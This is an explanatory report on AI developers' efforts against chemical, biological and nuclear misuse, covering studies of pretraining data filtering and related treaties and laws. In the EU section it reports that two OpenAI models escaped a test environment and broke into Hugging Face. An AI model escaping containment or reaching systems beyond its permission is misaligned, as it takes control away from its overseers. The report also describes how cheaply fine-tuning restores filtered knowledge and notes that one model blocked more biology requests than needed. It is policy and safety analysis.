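Chen and colleagues used a classifier to score the documents in a training set for harmful CBRN content and discarded those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text, with the same number of documents in each set. On WMDP questions, the unfiltered model scored 33.7 per cent and the filtered one 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so filtering reduced the score above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, or by a third. Scores for general knowledge, coding and ordinary science did not drop significantly.

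The reduction of a third amounts to about three fewer correct answers in every hundred, from a model that already knew little about the subject. Chen and colleagues did not test whether someone could restore the knowledge with further training. They found that adding their most accurate classifier as a second step made the results worse, perhaps because they had measured its accuracy on text written by models, which differs from real documents. Specialists could help by labelling real documents.

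O'Brien and colleagues got a stronger result in a joint project between EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two entries from a list of specialist terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier late in training to keep documents that were probably harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

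When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance on the biology questions. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not drop. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had tried to remove the knowledge after pretraining.

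The protection has two serious weaknesses. First, the filtered models could answer the questions when given a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web might not need to know the subject. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that a person could do the same search, which would limit how much the model helped. Second, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimated that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

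That matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. OpenAI tried filtering on gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. It reused the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison was much less controlled than Anthropic's, but it gave no sign that the cuts had much effect.

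Casper, O'Brien and colleagues concluded in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the success of filtering may depend on how developers do it. They also complained that companies often don't say how much they removed. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that AI companies could afford such research but "are incredibly secretive".

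Later experiments have improved the method. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had only the effect of cutting the computing by a factor of about 30. Models trained on token-filtered data also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This suggests that a model doesn't need to know a dangerous subject in detail to refuse questions about it, which directly addresses the March objection.

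In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to relearn the subject as it did after filtering alone.

Filtering has worked less well in specialised biology models. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins. This made the models moderately worse at tasks involving viruses and had little effect on other work. But about $80 of computing restored the lost performance, even in the largest model.

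Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate scientists need. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the trade-off as a choice between leaving some dangerous text in and taking some useful text out. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing dual-use knowledge in separate parts of a model that the developer can switch off. One experiment used separate modules for virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and a specialised kind of computer code. A company could then give vetted virologists access to the virology module without giving it to everyone. The method imitated five differently filtered models in a single training run, but the largest model in the study had only five billion parameters.

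*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends work on filters that developers can share. This would help smaller companies, since few could employ their own chemical weapons specialist. But a shared filter may reveal what its makers consider dangerous, so they would face the same objection raised in March.

### Can companies police themselves?

Even if a company keeps its files secure, it still judges how dangerous its own product is and decides what to do about it. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) argued that AI companies were building a private system of arms control. International weapons inspectors work under treaties and answer to governments, whereas specialists at Anthropic or OpenAI answer to managers in a competitive business, who can overrule or dismiss them. The specialists also have no formal duty to share findings with bodies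 such as the OPCW.

Sofi's best evidence was that Anthropic dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had required the company to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". If competition can lead Anthropic to drop a promise that important, it could also lead the company to weaken a policy manager's rules.

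OpenAI's executives reportedly worried about its models refusing too often, while Anthropic knowingly blocked more biology requests than it needed to when it launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's caution with one model is a weak guarantee of future caution, because managers can change their minds.

The practical case for doing this work inside the companies is that only the developer can see how people use its model and quickly change the model or its filters. An OPCW inspector could not have seen the chikungunya grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked in May. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* argues that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, so they need to help shape the rules. That is a good reason for companies to build the safeguards, but it doesn't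 justify letting them be the only judges of whether the safeguards are good enough.

Governments can do some of that judging, as the NNSA did when it checked the nuclear classifier. The UK AI Security Institute's researchers helped run both *Deep Ignorance* and the study of protein models, so public bodies can develop and test safeguards without a company's permission. But both studies used fairly small models. To check Claude or ChatGPT, public bodies still need the developer to give them access.

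### The competition for experts

Outside checks also depend on public bodies keeping enough experts, and Silicon Canals doubted they could. The Next Web reported that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates take government jobs. That figure is weak evidence about chemical weapons specialists, many of whom have worked for governments or international bodies.

A specialist might prevent more harm at a company whose model has many millions of users than in another year at a national laboratory, but nobody has shown whether this is true.

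### Are the advertisements publicity?

In April, Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Critics could say the same of the job advertisements from Anthropic and Altman's own company, OpenAI, because a company that needs a chemical weapons expert appears to have a very powerful product.

The cost of the hiring is, on its own, weak evidence that Anthropic meant its warnings, although Axios and The Next Web both treated the hiring as a sign that it did. Salaries of about $265,000 for 32 people come to roughly $8.5 million a year, which a large AI company could afford to spend on its image.

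The way the advertisements appeared is better evidence. A company seeking attention would probably have announced the jobs itself, but Anthropic's listing went largely unnoticed for two months and OpenAI reused a standard job description. More likely, the companies wanted the staff and journalists supplied the publicity, though the companies may not have minded.

The charge would be more convincing if the jobs went unfilled for years or if the specialists had no influence over the models. A company could weaken it by showing that a specialist's findings had delayed a launch or changed a rule. Anthropic rewrote its biology filter with help from experts, but it has not said whether anyone from the advertised jobs took part. It could provide stronger evidence by publishing test results for chemical weapons and explosives in as much detail as it does for biology.

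## What laws and treaties apply?

No treaty deals specifically with AI and weapons of mass destruction, so the claim made in March was partly right. But existing treaties ban any kind of help with making a chemical weapon, and by March 2026 both California and the European Union (EU) had rules on how AI companies must handle CBRN risk. None of these rules requires a company to employ a weapons specialist, and most don't mention conventional explosives, one of the two subjects in Anthropic's job title.

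The Jerusalem Post wrote that no international treaty "or comparable global framework" governed the use of AI in connection with such weapons. Other reports made the broader claim that no treaty or regulation covered the work, and that claim is much harder to defend.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Members may not develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. They also promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do anything it forbids, according to the text in NACWC's *Provisions of the Convention which shall have the force of law*, a schedule to an Indian statute. Guarguaglini's *What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world* lists Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan as never having signed, and Israel as having signed but not ratified.

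The Convention binds states, so it applies to companies through national law. Each member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the Convention forbids the state to do. India gave the Convention's main prohibitions the force of law directly. Pakistan rewrote them for individuals in an ordinance, reproduced in *Legislation*, that begins "No person shall" and keeps the words "in any way". In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly make a chemical weapon or knowingly help someone else make one.

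The Convention doesn't mention AI, partly because negotiators finished it in 1992, thirty years before ChatGPT, and partly because it defines chemical weapons mainly by their purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and in a quantity that fits that purpose. The definition doesn't depend on how the person learned to make the chemical, so someone who made a nerve agent with a chatbot's help would break the same law as someone who used a library.

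The chatbot developer's legal position is less certain. The US offence requires knowledge. If a customer got past a company's filters and used the answers to make a weapon, the company could say it didn't know, since it had tried to block such requests. That defence would be weaker if an analyst had identified the customer's plan and the company had kept serving them. The law therefore gives companies a reason to act on what they discover, but it doesn't require them to test their models, read flagged conversations or look for dangerous customers, which is most of what the advertised jobs involve.

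US chemical weapons law doesn't cover every poisoning. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction under that law for trying to poison her husband's lover, because it did not think Congress meant the law to cover an ordinary local crime. Many of the people who reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons may have been in a situation more like Bond's than a chemical attack. Other criminal laws would still apply to them.

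### Biological weapons and Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Its ban on assistance covers help to states and international organisations and does not mention individuals. However, members must use national law to prevent anyone on their territory from making such weapons.

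This treaty is weaker than the chemical one. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, pointed out in December 2026 that it has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science. The OPCW sends inspectors to chemical plants, but there is no equivalent organisation for biology, the field where AI companies have found the most cause for concern.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, fills a gap in both treaties by focusing on people and groups who don't act for a state. Every UN member, including the four outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, must have laws that stop such people and groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or helping others to do so. Members must also control exports of related materials and technology. The resolution doesn't mention AI, but a government could use it as a basis for rules on AI companies.

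### Explosives and dirty bombs

Conventional explosives fall outside all three agreements. They aren't chemical weapons because they harm people through blast, heat and fragments rather than toxicity. Two other treaties deal mainly with attackers. One from 1997 requires its members to punish people who bomb public places, and one from 2005 covers dirty bombs.

A 1999 US law comes closer to addressing the chatbot problem, though Congress passed it with human teachers in mind. The law makes it a federal crime to teach someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that they intend to use the lesson in a violent federal crime. A company might again reply that it did not know what the customer intended, but that would be hard to argue if the customer had told the chatbot and an employee had read the conversation.

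### Export controls and hiring

Some export rules apply to the specialists' own work. OpenAI based its "U.S. persons" condition on the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods and technology, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military goods and technology. Both apply to technical information as well as objects.

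Sharing information can count as an export even if the information never leaves the country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled file to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, US law treats this as an export to India, which the Commerce rules call a "deemed export". The company needs a licence if it would have needed one to send the same information to India. It needs no licence to show the file to US persons, including permanent residents.

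Published information, including textbooks and most scientific papers, is generally exempt, but unpublished details of how to produce or handle a controlled substance may not be. A team that tests a model without safeguards, or writes a guide to marking its answers, can't always tell in advance whether the work will produce such unpublished details.

The rules allow a company to hire foreigners if it obtains a licence or keeps them away from controlled files. But applying for a licence takes time, and separating files is awkward in a small team, so a company may prefer to exclude foreign applicants from the start. This could seriously limit hiring for chemical weapons work. Anthropic hoped to recruit from the OPCW and the IAEA, whose staff come from all over the world.

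The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US government treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out. An AI company therefore can't freely write its own tests of whether a model could design a nuclear weapon, which helps explain why Anthropic relied on the NNSA.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

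The European Commission describes the EU's AI Act as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI anywhere. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act's preamble gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks as an example of systemic risks, including the possibility that a model could make weapons easier to develop.

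A code of practice from July 2025 details how developers can meet the AI Act's obligations. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called the code "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, add protections and assess it again. Before they put a model on the market, they must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the risks and protections, according to the law firm BCLP. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for developers to use at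 least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk.

This is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI already did under their own frameworks, but an outside authority can now check. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also have a model taken off the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the BBC published its story in March, the duties were in force but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring them.

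The AI Office may struggle to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and those staff have to cover every developer and all four risks.

The office also depends on companies to tell it about incidents. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations. A chemical weapons specialist whose managers ignored a bad test result could use it.

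### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

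The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model that gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The definition brings the idea of uplift into law by excluding information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model.

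SB 53 makes a company's framework enforceable but lets the company decide most of what goes in it. If Anthropic broke its Responsible Scaling Policy, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation. But Anthropic could change the policy first if it published the new version and its reasons, so the law would probably not have stopped it from dropping its commitment to pause development. The maximum fine is also small, roughly what Anthropic offered to pay four policy managers for a year.

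Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must report within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. An incident involving weapons counts only if harm has occurred, so developers don't have to file a report when they refuse to tell a customer how to make a chemical weapon and close the customer's account.

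The law also protects whistleblowers among employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Both jobs advertised in March, Anthropic's policy manager and OpenAI's researcher, fit that description. A company may not punish these employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to bring it closer to California's law, but kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

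| Rule | What it requires on CBRN risk | Who enforces it | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories must always include CBRN | European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
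| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Explosives are missing from all three. A model that helped someone build a large conventional bomb would not meet California's definition, even if the bomb killed hundreds of people, unless the model had acted largely on its own. The EU code requires developers to look for other systemic risks, and a developer could include explosives among them. Anthropic's work on high-yield explosives is therefore mostly voluntary.

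### Bills in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of these laws. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. The testers could consult the NNSA. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

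Federal action could also weaken the existing rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of light regulation. The order can't repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down or Congress could override it.

### Does any rule require a weapons specialist?

None of these rules requires a company to employ a weapons specialist, though the EU code comes closest. Signatories consult experts and run red teaming and uplift studies, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the code, teams that evaluate models should combine AI skills with knowledge of the risk in question, and signatories must generally also use independent outside evaluators.

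Doing all this for chemical weapons would be hard without a chemist, but the chemist could be a consultant or work for a contractor. OpenAI's researcher needed no knowledge of weapons, which the code allows as long as somebody else on the team has it. California's law lets the company choose its own staff.

The rules may still have encouraged some hiring, since a company that has to report on CBRN risk needs people who can write the report. But they can't explain all of it, because Anthropic was already recruiting for this kind of work by July 2024, before the EU act entered into force and more than a year before California passed its law.

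### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW released its first full report on AI on 11 March 2026, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue of arms-control papers. Anthropic's advertisement appeared on LinkedIn at about the same time and received far more attention.

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the work of 15 experts from 14 countries, who spent 2025 studying how AI could affect the Convention. They found that language models, chemical design software and automated laboratories could all be used in ways that undermine it, sometimes unknowingly. They were particularly worried about combinations of these tools. Someone who designs a molecule with AI and orders the work from a remote laboratory may never buy the chemicals or equipment that inspectors and customs officers look for. Such services also complicate export control, because know-how can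 be shared across borders online.

The experts made 16 recommendations. They said the OPCW should keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for chemistry, tell those companies about the Convention, and form partnerships with AI developers. They also said it should list signs of misuse that national authorities can recognise, such as unusual patterns of queries. The report discusses measures for companies too, including identity checks, filters, and pre-release tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI already use all three in some form.

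One recommendation is that the OPCW hire data scientists and software engineers. The chemical weapons inspectors were already looking for people who understood AI when the AI companies advertised for chemical weapons experts in March. Recruiting was probably easier for the companies, given the salaries they offered.

The experts also want the OPCW to consider using AI to explore chemicals related to known weapons and possible ways of making them, so that it can prepare for new threats. This bears on Hare's question about whether such work is safe, because the results would be at least as sensitive as anything in an AI company's test set. The treaty's scientific advisers evidently think that defenders sometimes have to produce dangerous knowledge, though governments would supervise the OPCW's work.

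The recommendations are not binding, and most concern the OPCW's own operations. OPCW inspectors check sites that make or handle certain chemicals. An AI company that deals only in text has no such site to declare, so inspectors have no routine reason to visit it.

### Proposals for a new agreement

The AiXist Consortium (2025), a group of non-governmental organisations concerned with AI and existential risk, called on the Chemical Weapons Convention's members to adopt measures on AI. This would be quicker than negotiating a new treaty, because the members already meet every year and have an organisation to carry out their decisions, but the measures would cover only chemical weapons.

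A working group met in Geneva in the week of 7 December 2026 to finish four years of talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to agree on recommendations that week so that the treaty's review conference could adopt them in 2027. The draft recommendations include a mechanism for assessing scientific advances, and members are also discussing compliance and verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The mechanism could examine AI regularly. IAP, a network of scientific academies, tested the idea in February 2024, when 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste to discuss AI and biological security and called for continuous review.

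The broadest proposal is a UN convention on AI safeguards. Guterres's successor will face calls for one, according to Euronews' *UN increases its warnings over AI, including biological warfare threat* (2026). The UN's existing scientific panel on AI, which issued its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July, assesses evidence but has no power to make rules. Even if governments wanted a convention, it would take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade of formal negotiation and another four years to take effect.

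### How far was the claim right?

The Jerusalem Post's version was accurate if "governing" means specific rules for AI. It could still mislead readers into thinking that international law did not cover someone who made a chemical weapon with a chatbot's help, although nearly every country has promised to forbid making chemical weapons. The broader version, that no regulation covered the work, was wrong when it appeared, because California's law had been in force for more than two months, the EU's duties for seven months, and US export controls for decades.

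Hare's complaint about secrecy has held up better. Developers' reports to the EU's AI Office are not generally public, and California lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. Some of that secrecy is necessary, but the public still cannot check whether Anthropic's tests for chemical weapons are any good. No AI law specifically requires the company to test for explosives.
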